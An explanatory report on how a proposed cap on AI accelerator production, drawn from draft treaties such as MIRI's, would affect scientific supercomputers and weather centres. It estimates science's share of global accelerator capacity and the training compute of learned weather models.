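# Supercomputers and scientific computing under a cap on AI accelerator production

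## What would a cap on accelerator production be, and why would it reach scientific computers?

A cap on accelerator production would be an agreed limit on how many AI chips, or how much total computing capacity in them, the world's factories may make each year. Its proponents want to slow or stop the development of AI systems that nobody could control. They focus on chips because chips are physical and expensive, and come from a handful of companies. No government has adopted such a cap. If one did, it would also affect scientific computing, because most of the largest scientific supercomputers run on the same kinds of chip. A weather centre or national laboratory that wanted a new machine would be buying from the same limited supply as the AI companies.

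The idea is still uncommon, even among people who want a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found chip production caps in only two. One is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat of human extinction. The other is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who call their scheme a "Compute Pause Button". (Koopmanschap had a hand in both the comparison and the Pause Button.)

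### Chips, operations and digits

An accelerator is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. It works best when applying one simple operation to a very large block of numbers, while an ordinary central processor can run a varied list of instructions quickly.

Engineers count that work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One addition or multiplication of two numbers is one FLOP, so FLOP measures the size of a job, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a machine. The distinction matters in treaty drafting. A job of 10^24 FLOP is the same size whether it takes a day or a decade. The MIRI team use the Nvidia H100 as their unit of computing capacity. It is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and on their assumptions a single H100 would need about 32 years to complete a job of 10^24 FLOP.

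The "16-bit" in that rating is the amount of storage used for each number, which limits how many digits it can keep. Double precision, or FP64, uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 decimal digits. Low-precision formats use 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and a 16-bit number keeps only about three digits. Many simulation codes need double precision because they advance in many thousands of small steps, each starting from the result of the last. In a simulation of the atmosphere, for example, rounding errors can build up over these steps until the answer is useless. Training a neural network means repeatedly making small changes to billions of parameters to improve its outputs. These changes are already noisy, so losing a few digits rarely matters.

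The same chip can serve both scientific computing and AI mostly because their underlying arithmetic is similar. A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and applies the same equations in each one, while a neural network multiplies large tables of numbers together. Both jobs can keep thousands of arithmetic units busy if memory supplies data fast enough, and both outgrow a single chip and then depend on fast links between many chips. Chipmakers have been able to put 64-bit and low-precision circuits on the same piece of silicon and sell it to both sets of customers.

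A supercomputer is a large number of processors connected by a fast network so that they can all work on one problem. No fixed speed separates supercomputers from other big computers. The TOP500 list ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that times how long a machine takes to solve a very large set of linear equations in double precision. An AI company could enter its data centre in the list by running the test.

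Training produces a model, and inference is the use of a finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot a question. Scher and colleagues would stop large-scale training but let inference on existing models continue.

### What a treaty could limit

A limit can apply to training runs, clusters of chips, or chip production, and each would affect scientists quite differently.

A limit on training runs counts the FLOP used to train one AI model. It does not cover simulations, so the only scientists it affects are those who train large models. A limit on all calculations would also restrict simulations, which are very large. An exascale supercomputer, which does 10^18 operations a second, would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days.

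A limit on cluster size applies to the total FLOP/s in one place or on one network, whatever the owner uses them for, so it covers simulation laboratories as well as AI companies. A laboratory over the limit is usually supervised, though, and can still run its models.

A production cap is the most awkward of these limits for science because it applies before anyone has decided what a given chip is for. Unless a rule sets chips aside for harmless buyers, a laboratory whose work worries nobody can still fail to get its chips because another buyer came first or paid more.

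If a treaty also banned frontier training, however, AI companies would lose one of their main reasons to buy accelerators, and chips might become easier for everyone else to get. Whether laboratories ran short would depend on how low the cap was and how much demand for inference remained. Neither proposal gives a number for the cap, so it is impossible to tell from them.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty, with commentary on each article, in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

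Article IV would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the coalition could monitor them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. Further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 limit is slightly below the state of the art in mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit.

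Simulations fall outside the definition of a training run, which covers "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other learning methods. A model of a hurricane or a fusion reactor has no such parameters to optimise, so it is exempt however many operations it takes. Some cases are less clear. Weather centres, for instance, use gradient methods to fit the starting state of a forecast to the latest observations. On an ordinary reading, a forecast model is not an AI and this fitting is not a training run, but Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI is possibly too broad. Scientists who train neural networks are clearly covered. They would need approval above 10^22 FLOP, and the ban would apply at 10^24 FLOP, unless the coalition's technical body granted them an exemption.

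The draft directly covers scientific machines through its definition of a "covered chip cluster", which is any set of AI chips, in one place or on one network, with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. The thresholds are 15,824 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. The draft's examples include three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building and "every supercomputer". Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many university departments as well as the national laboratories.

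The definition of an AI chip is also broad. It names GPUs and can include hardware that was not meant for AI but could be effectively repurposed for it. Scher and colleagues say that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips, so they use total capacity instead. Their alternative measure of capacity multiplies speed by the number of bits in each operation. By that formula, a machine whose chips could do only 64-bit arithmetic would reach the limit at about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, if its chips counted as AI chips. Some supercomputers contain only general-purpose processors and no accelerators. The example of "every supercomputer" suggests that these machines are covered, but the phrase "AI chips" suggests that they may not be, so an annex would have to settle the question.

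The line is set low, and includes machines that do physics, because a machine could quickly be switched to AI work. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, the banned threshold. A thousand would reach 10^24 in under twelve days, and ten thousand in little more than one day. A supercomputer with ten thousand H100s could therefore cross the threshold over a weekend, even if it had only ever run climate models.

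Owners of covered clusters would face reporting requirements and inspections. Each country would have 120 days to bring its covered clusters into declared facilities, would update its register of chips at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would have continuous access to check what the chips were doing. Large data centres could stay where they are, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would mostly have to move into shared, secure facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this too onerous, since cloud computing customers already work that way, though a university department with its own machine room might disagree. Countries would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computing hardware. This would conflict with the design of a supercomputer that mixes the two, although according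 to the commentary the separation is not strictly necessary.

The production cap is in Article VI(7), after rules that would require every new AI chip to be tracked from fabrication to installation and would halt output at any factory where tracking proved impossible. The coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China acting by consensus, "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". The limits are meant to prevent any country from building so much manufacturing capacity that it could leave the agreement and race ahead. They should leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications".

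The cap is optional, and the paragraph gives no figure for it. The paragraph also doesn't list the approved applications or identify who would approve them, so it is unclear whether a bigger climate computer would count. Replacing existing chips seems to be allowed, which matters because Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years.

But replacing old chips would help laboratories less than it does now. Laboratories usually get a much faster machine each time they renew, largely because each generation of chips is better than the last. Article VIII of the same draft would ban research into more powerful or more efficient AI chips. With designs frozen, a laboratory that replaced its chips one for one would have roughly the same machine as before, and all its growth would have to come from the "modest expansion".

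Scher and colleagues also consider a harsher alternative, a complete stop to AI chip production if monitoring the factories proved infeasible. They reject it because of the benefits the chips could bring. They mention the loss to AI applications but not to simulation, which would also suffer as machines wore out.

Laboratories could not easily avoid a cap by switching suppliers, either, because so few companies make advanced chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, two or three companies dominate the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone builds the lithography machines. China's own supply chain is still emerging. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude from the same concentration that governments could halt new production altogether if they had to, though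 they assess only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

### Quotas in the Pause Button paper

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe in more detail how a cap would work. Governments would first agree on which chips count as high-performance, based on computing density, memory bandwidth or scores on a standard machine-learning benchmark. Countries or blocs (they suggest the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan) would allocate quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement. A manufacturer would need a licence to produce above a set level, and one that cheated could face fines or lose access to lithography machines and design software. Inspectors would compare the record of each wafer batch with what the factory shipped. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed.

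Two existing systems serve as models for the cap, and the choice between them would matter to scientists. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly production quotas for controlled substances based on projections of legitimate use. A similar chip quota would start from an estimate of what laboratories, hospitals and businesses need, so an allocation for science would follow naturally. OPEC, the oil producers' group, coordinates total output for strategic and economic ends, regardless of how buyers use the oil. Under a chip cap of that kind, laboratories would compete on price with everyone else.

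Al Ramiah and colleagues do not choose between the two, and their section on production controls reserves no share for science. They do note that AI chips' many civilian uses make tracking difficult. They also take from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the idea of a bargain in which states give up dangerous capabilities and get safe access to beneficial ones. A supercomputer for climate research looks like an obvious candidate for such access, but someone would still have to decide how many chips to allow.

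They also cite a figure from regulatory discussions for cluster capacity of 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about 100,000 H100s. The MIRI line is far lower, at 16 H100s. A university cluster could be well below the higher threshold and hundreds of times above the lower one.

### Where politics stood in late 2026

Governments already control who may buy accelerators. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries, a precedent that Scher and colleagues list. These controls restrict where chips go but don't limit how many factories make. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the draft treaty did not exist.

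The strongest American bill of 2026 targets artificial superintelligence rather than chip production. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules, and prison terms of up to 20 years. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), judged it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions export controls as one tool for stopping superintelligence abroad, but lists no limit on chip output and no exemption for research. This is weak evidence on both points because the summary may not cover everything in the bill, though a production cap would be a large thing to leave out.

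Democrats then won sweeping victories in the November midterm elections, and two proposals from inside the industry followed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree not to push their models past common limits until they better understood and monitored AI behaviour. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Pachocki named no starting value. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined possible legislation. Common Dreams, a progressive news outlet, listed its main elements as risk assessments before training, independent testing with government power to block a model, evaluators inside companies, safety thresholds, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help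 build its successor. These measures all concern how companies train and use models, and none would change how many accelerators anyone makes. Amodei added that he still thought stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

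## How much of the world's accelerator output do scientific machines use?

Scientific machines use very little of the world's accelerator output. Six leading scientific supercomputers together have about as much 16-bit computing speed as 160,000 H100s, which was roughly half a percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026. Their share of newly made chips is even smaller, because AI companies have increased their purchases much faster than laboratories have. Both shares are rough estimates, mostly because nobody knows the world total precisely.

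### Six machines in H100-equivalents

Scientific machines and AI data centres often contain different chips, so comparing them means converting both to H100-equivalents, at 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s each.

Lux, for example, opened in November 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, it has over 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators with a combined peak of 20 exaFLOP/s (2 × 10^19 FLOP/s) in 8-bit arithmetic. The MI355X is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so Lux's 16-bit peak is about 10^19 FLOP/s. An H100's 16-bit peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so Lux counts as roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than its chip count because each MI355X is about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

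The table does the same for five other machines. The chip counts are approximate, and the speeds are manufacturers' peak ratings, which real programs don't reach.

| Machine | Operator | Accelerator | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | Intel Data Center GPU Max | 64,000 | 839 | 54,000 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | AMD MI300A | 45,000 | 981 | 45,000 |
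| JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | 989 | 24,000 |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | AMD MI250X | 38,000 | 383 | 15,000 |
| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Nvidia GH200 | 11,000 | 989 | 11,000 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | AMD MI355X | 4,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |

This order differs from the TOP500 list, where El Capitan and Frontier both rank above Aurora. Frontier is a third faster than Aurora on HPL, the double-precision benchmark used for that ranking, but Aurora has more than three times Frontier's 16-bit speed. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would therefore count Aurora as a far larger machine than Frontier, even though Aurora does less double-precision work.

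TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 11,340,000 cores for El Capitan, which helps to check these counts. That total includes both processor cores and graphics units. Each MI300A chip has 24 processor cores and 228 graphics units, or 252 in all, so El Capitan must have 45,000 chips.

The other check is electricity use. The table's four exascale machines, Aurora, El Capitan, Frontier and JUPITER, use 109 megawatts in total, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would put the four machines at 109,000. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need a little over 10 gigawatts, or about 670 watts each, which would put the four at 163,000. The table's figure of 138,000 is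 between these two estimates.

### Share of the installed stock

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centres. Their combined capacity in November 2026 was 15.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. The four exascale machines equal 0.9 percent of that capacity, and all six machines equal 1 percent.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts those 96 sites at 45 percent of the world's capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Dividing their 15.8 million H100-equivalents by 45 percent gives a world total of about 35 million, with a range of 20 to 53 million. The bottom of that range is hard to believe, since Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* put the total at 20.2 million by the end of March. The six scientific machines make up about 0.45 percent of a 35 million total, and would make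 up only 0.8 percent of a 20 million total.

(Epoch bases its H100-equivalents on 8-bit speed. For most recent chips that makes no difference, because they double their speed at 8 bits just as the H100 does. Frontier's older chips gain nothing and would count for half as much, which would take about 7,000 off the total.)

The two largest AI sites that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have 2.1 million H100-equivalents, about 13 times the total for all six scientific machines in the table. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

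Most of the remaining 29 percent is not used for science either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch breakdown of 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million belong to companies that Epoch could name and 1.12 million to China. (These are probably H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since the total matches Epoch's March figure.) Everyone else owns the other 3.36 million, or 17 percent. That share should include nearly all the accelerators that laboratories and universities outside China own, but it also includes those of many smaller companies. It excludes Aurora, the largest machine in the table, because Epoch's ownership data do not cover Intel chips.

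The TOP500 list allows a tighter estimate. The four exascale machines supply 5.2 of the 19.6 exaFLOP/s that all 500 machines achieve on HPL. If the other machines had the same ratio of 16-bit to double-precision speed, the whole list would equal about 520,000 H100-equivalents. The ratio is higher in newer machines, which are designed more for AI. Lux, for example, scored 0.22 exaFLOP/s on HPL, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*. If every machine on the list had Lux's ratio, the total would be about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

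That would make the whole list between 1.5 and 2.6 percent of the world's capacity. The share used for science is probably smaller, because the list includes company machines such as Microsoft's Eagle, AMD gets about half of Lux's time, and the machine in first place, China's LineShine, contains no accelerators. But the list also leaves out machines whose owners do not submit results and any computing that scientists rent from cloud companies.

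### Share of a year's output

A production cap would apply to new chips, so science's share of current output matters more than its share of the chips already installed.

Epoch's figures imply that world capacity grew from 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026 to about 35 million in early November. That is an increase of about 15 million in seven months, or 25 million a year. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives a growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022, and applying that rate to the November total gives nearly the same annual increase. Output must be a little higher than this, because some new chips replace old ones.

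Over the six months to November, the combined HPL speed of the TOP500 rose by 4.4 percent, or about 0.8 exaFLOP/s. That is between 22,000 and 38,000 H100-equivalents, using the same two conversions as before, while the world added around 12 million. The list's share of the new capacity was 0.2 or 0.3 percent, about an eighth of its share of existing capacity.

One would expect this gap between the two shares when one group of buyers grows much faster than another. The exascale laboratories ordered their machines when the AI industry was far smaller, and those machines still make up a noticeable part of the total. Half a year is also a short period for measuring purchases by customers who buy one enormous machine and then nothing for five years, since a single large delivery could multiply the half-year figure.

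### Machines on order

Such deliveries may be coming. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy, Nvidia and Oracle announced two machines for Argonne: Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. A Blackwell chip is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so the pair would add about 275,000 H100-equivalents, far more than the six machines in the table have now. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also plans to build a machine, Doudna, with Nvidia's next generation of chips. None of the three was among the ten fastest machines on the November 2026 list.

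Oak Ridge expects delivery of Discovery, its next flagship supercomputer, in 2028, according to The Vanguard USA. Japan plans to have FugakuNEXT, the successor to Fugaku, running around 2030, according to JST (2025), the country's science and technology agency.

Solstice and Equinox would raise the scientific machines' total from 160,000 to about 435,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 percent of the world's capacity in November 2026. If world capacity kept growing 3.3 times a year, it would reach about 115 million H100-equivalents by November 2027, and the scientific machines would have less than 0.4 percent of it. Their share could therefore shrink even though their computing power had nearly tripled.

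Under a cap, the world total would grow more slowly, so the same machines would make up a larger share of it. The cap's starting date would matter a great deal to individual laboratories. If it took effect in 2027, Argonne might already have Solstice, while Oak Ridge would still need a large share of a much smaller supply to build Discovery.

### Why did so few new machines join the TOP500?

Some people already see signs that AI companies are crowding science out. The November 2026 TOP500 list had 27 new machines, the fewest ever "by a wide margin", according to TOP500 (2026), and the top ten did not change. The previous low was 44, in November 2020. The November 2025 list had 45, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025).

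The list's organisers, as quoted by ITPro, point to the five big American companies' 71 percent share and conclude that growth has shifted "toward AI factories, and from capability systems to capacity systems". A capability system runs one very large job, and a capacity system runs many smaller jobs at once. ITPro also blames the shortage of new machines on AI companies' dominance of the market, which has made memory and other components hard to get. It attributes this view to TOP500, but the passages it quotes describe only where growth has gone.

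The two explanations have different implications for a cap. If growth has moved elsewhere, laboratories are still getting the machines they planned and only look small next to the AI industry. If AI companies are outbidding laboratories, science is already short of chips, and a cap would worsen the shortage.

Several facts favour the first explanation. By Tom's Hardware's count, the number of machines with accelerators rose from 275 to 291 in six months, so at least some buyers were getting accelerators. The speed needed to enter the list rose by 7.3 percent, and the machine in 50th place was 12 percent faster than the one in 50th place in June.

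Slow turnover is also much older than the AI boom. In 2007 around 300 new machines could join a single list. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown to 2008 and links the list's weaker growth to the end of Dennard scaling, the long period when engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without using more power per unit of chip area. After that, each new machine improved less on the one before, so owners had less reason to replace theirs quickly. Turnover hit a record low in 2020 (TOP500, 2020), two years before ChatGPT. Some owners may also have stopped submitting their machines. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) noted that interest among submitters had been waning for years.

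None of this fully explains the fall from 45 to 27 in a single year, when components were scarce. The largest newcomer, South Korea's Hanggang, offers some evidence about the cause, but it is ambiguous. The machine uses Nvidia's GH200, from the same generation as the H100, although The Decoder reported in January that most of Nvidia's AI revenue already came from the newer B300. The newer chips may have been too expensive or unavailable, or the Koreans may have chosen their chip years ago, as public buyers often do.

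The list alone is enough to show that growth has moved to AI data centres. AI companies may plausibly have outbid laboratories, but this is unproven. Order books would show whether laboratories had to wait longer, pay more or accept smaller machines because AI companies had ordered first. ITPro does not name any laboratory to which this happened.

### What would science need under a cap?

If a treaty cut world output by 90 percent, it would fall from 25 million H100-equivalents a year to 2.5 million. Laboratories that replaced their machines every five years with new ones of the same speed would need a fifth of their total capacity each year. For the six machines, which total 160,000 H100-equivalents, that is 32,000 a year, or 0.13 percent of output today and 1.3 percent under the cap.

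| Machines to replace | H100-equivalents | Needed each year | Share of output today | Share if output fell to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six in the first table | 160,000 | 32,000 | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Those six plus Solstice and Equinox | 435,000 | 87,000 | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| The whole TOP500, on the high estimate | 900,000 | 180,000 | 0.7% | 7% |

All these figures assume no growth. A laboratory that wanted each new machine to be twice as fast as the last would need twice the share.

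If the leading laboratories need only 1 to 4 percent of even a drastically reduced supply, as the table suggests, governments could set those chips aside for science and still deny AI companies almost everything the cap was meant to deny them. The exempt chips could still be harmful, however, because every machine in the first table is big enough to cross the MIRI draft's training limit within days.

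The pessimistic case starts from how small scientific budgets are next to AI spending. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, whereas the Department of Energy's deal with AMD for both Lux and Discovery is worth $1 billion. If total spending on accelerators stayed the same after the cap, with a tenth as many chips for sale, the average price would rise tenfold. Laboratories with fixed budgets would keep their 0.13 percent share of output, but that share would fall from 32,000 H100-equivalents a year to 3,200. That is enough for one machine the size of Lux every three years, shared among all the laboratories in the first table.

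Prices might rise less than that if the treaty also banned frontier training, and governments could give their laboratories more money. But an AI company that earns revenue from each chip can pay more as chips become scarce, whereas a weather model brings in no such revenue.

The two readings are compatible because both follow from science's small share. Reserving 1.3 percent of output would only slightly reduce the supply for other buyers. Without a reservation, the laboratories would have to increase their share tenfold in an auction against some of the richest companies in the world to keep the machines they have.

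## What do weather centres and other sciences use accelerators for?

Scientists use accelerators mainly to simulate physical systems and to train neural networks. Weather centres do both. Their traditional forecasts come from physics models, most of which still run on ordinary processors. Newer forecasts come from neural networks, which need much less computing but run on the chips that a production cap would limit. A national weather service can run detailed forecasts on a few hundred accelerators, a small number by the AI industry's standards.

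### From observations to a forecast

Forecasters begin with observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other instruments. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, processes more than 50 billion observations a day. These still leave large gaps, especially over the oceans, but a physics model needs a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for every box of its grid.

Data assimilation fills those gaps by adjusting a recent short-range forecast to fit new observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 35 countries support, uses a method called 4D-Var. It searches for the starting state from which the model best reproduces several hours of observations. The result is an "analysis", a complete estimate of the atmosphere from which the next forecast starts (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

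The physics model then applies the equations for air movement, heat and moisture in every box, and advances the whole atmosphere by a few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast. The boxes in ECMWF's model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), are 9 km wide. Halving their width would require four times as many boxes at each level and roughly twice as many time steps, so about eight times as much computing. Weather centres can therefore always use a faster machine.

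Small errors in the analysis grow over the course of the forecast. Centres therefore run the model many times from slightly different starting states, and the spread of this "ensemble" indicates how far to trust the forecast. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, runs 11 forecasts with a 1 km grid eight times a day and 21 forecasts with a 2.1 km grid four times a day, according to Hupp (2025). Its assimilation system also runs 41 copies of the 1 km model and updates them every hour.

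### How a neural network forecasts the weather

Developers train a learned model on a record of past weather instead of giving it equations of motion. A weather centre makes this record, called a reanalysis, by running one modern assimilation system over decades of old observations. Most developers use ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known weather-forecasting network from Google DeepMind. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead from the weather now and six hours ago. It represents the weather at any moment as 227 numbers at each of about a million points around the globe. Training on 39 years of ERA5 data adjusted the network's 36.7 million parameters to minimise its squared errors. GraphCast forecasts ten days ahead in 40 steps, feeding its predictions back in as input. This takes less than a minute on one TPU v4,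 an accelerator that Google designs for AI.

ECMWF built a similar model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It produces a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one Nvidia A100, the chip that preceded the H100, whereas a physics forecast needs on the order of a thousand processors (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS*). Much of the reduction in computing comes from advancing the forecast six hours in a single step. AIFS's 31 km grid is also coarser than the IFS's.

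### Which centres run physics models on GPUs?

In 2015 MeteoSwiss became the first national weather service to choose GPUs for its operational forecasts, with 96 Nvidia K80 accelerators at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, according to CSCS (2015). Since 28 May 2024 it has run a newer model, ICON, on part of the Alps supercomputer. That part has 44 nodes with four A100s each, according to Hupp. Those 176 chips are equivalent to about 56 H100s, more than three times the cluster size at which regulation would start under the MIRI draft. A second cluster for backup and research has up to 54 more GPU nodes.

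ECMWF has adapted the IFS to GPUs but does not depend on them. ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility* describes its present supercomputer as four clusters of 1,920 main computing nodes, each with two 64-core AMD processors. That comes to almost a million cores. Lange, Reuter and colleagues report in *GPU-adaptation of the IFS for EuroHPC machines* that ECMWF wanted a GPU version partly to let more chipmakers compete for its next contract and partly to use Europe's shared supercomputers. They ran a 48-hour forecast at the full 9 km resolution on 40 of JUPITER's GPUs. Their first, unoptimised GPU version was already competitive with the highly optimised processor version. ECMWF plans to include the GPU code in Cycle 50r2, a coming release of the IFS.

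The Met Office's new supercomputer, a cloud service that Microsoft manages, uses around 1.8 million processor cores. A cap on accelerators would have little direct effect on a machine like that unless the cap also covered general-purpose processors.

ECMWF's next supercomputer will need both CPUs and GPUs. The contract for the present one ends in October 2027, and ECMWF wants suppliers to install the replacement in phases during that year. ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF) Clarifications* (2025) describes four identical partitions for physics models, which suppliers can build without GPUs. Two others must have GPUs, to run learned models and train small and medium-sized ones. A seventh partition is for large-scale training, and the supplier may put it outside ECMWF's data centre in Bologna. The GPUs in these three partitions need not support double precision,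 because AIFS doesn't use it. A production cap that began in 2027 could therefore delay the AI partitions without delaying the physics ones.

### Learned models in daily use

ECMWF made AIFS operational in February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 forecasts on 1 July (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS has errors 5 to 15 percent smaller than the IFS for most variables at ranges of up to 15 days, and that it forecasts rain up to a day further ahead with the same accuracy. AIFS is also much better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones, but it tends to make them too weak. ECMWF still considers the IFS "indispensable" for fine detail and for the interactions between atmosphere, ocean and ice.

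GraphCast did similarly well against ECMWF's most detailed physics forecast of the time, with smaller errors on 90 percent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast range. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of the comparison because of known biases in ERA5's rainfall data. Most of GraphCast's losses were in the stratosphere, which its training gave little weight.

These scores slightly overstate the learned models' skill because they use squared error. A model that forecasts a sharp storm 100 km from where it occurs is penalised twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting a storm in the wrong place. It can score better by predicting a broad, mild disturbance over the whole area, so networks trained on squared error learn to blur their forecasts at longer ranges. Lam and colleagues checked how much this mattered by blurring both sets of forecasts by whatever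 amount gave each the best score. GraphCast still did better on 88 percent of the comparisons, so most of its advantage was real. But blurring hides how strong a storm might be, which someone deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know. Lang and colleagues reported early results in which training towards probabilistic scores kept the forecasts sharp.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced three AI systems in December 2025. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, AIGFS, as a Google DeepMind model that NOAA trained further. A 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and 0.3 percent of the computing that NOAA's physics model needs, though TechSpot points out that this excludes the computing used for training. The second system is an ensemble of 31 AI forecasts. It needs 9 percent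 of the computing of NOAA's physics ensemble and stays useful for 18 to 24 hours longer, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The third combines the AI and physics ensembles to make 62 forecasts, and insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that it consistently beat both in initial tests.

The Met Office is more cautious. Its learned model, FastNet, is not yet operational, although it now matches the office's global physics model on average error, according to the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*. The Met Office is also testing Google's WeatherNext 3. It expects AI to complement physics models rather than replace them, according to its *Exploring future forecasting*.

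### How much computing does training take?

The number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the run together give an upper limit on the FLOP a training run used. GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 chips, each with a peak of 275 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

32 × 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 2.42 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP

Real runs fall well short of peak speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the table also gives each total at 30 percent of peak, a reasonable guess for models of this kind. The table includes Aurora, Microsoft's weather and air-quality model, which is unrelated to Argonne's supercomputer of the same name. The model has 1.3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast.

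| Model | Chips | Training time | FLOP at peak speed | FLOP at 30% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 32 TPU v4 | 4 weeks | 2.1 × 10^22 | 0.6 × 10^22 |
| AIFS (2024 version) | 64 A100 | 1 week | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.4 × 10^22 |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 32 A100 | 2.5 weeks | 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.5 × 10^22 |

All three are close to 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft would begin to require approval, and at most about 2 percent of the 10^24 FLOP at which it would ban training. GraphCast passed 10^22 only if its chips averaged more than 47 percent of their peak speed, so it was probably just below. An inspector who knew only which chips a centre had used, and for how long, could not tell whether each run was above or below the approval threshold.

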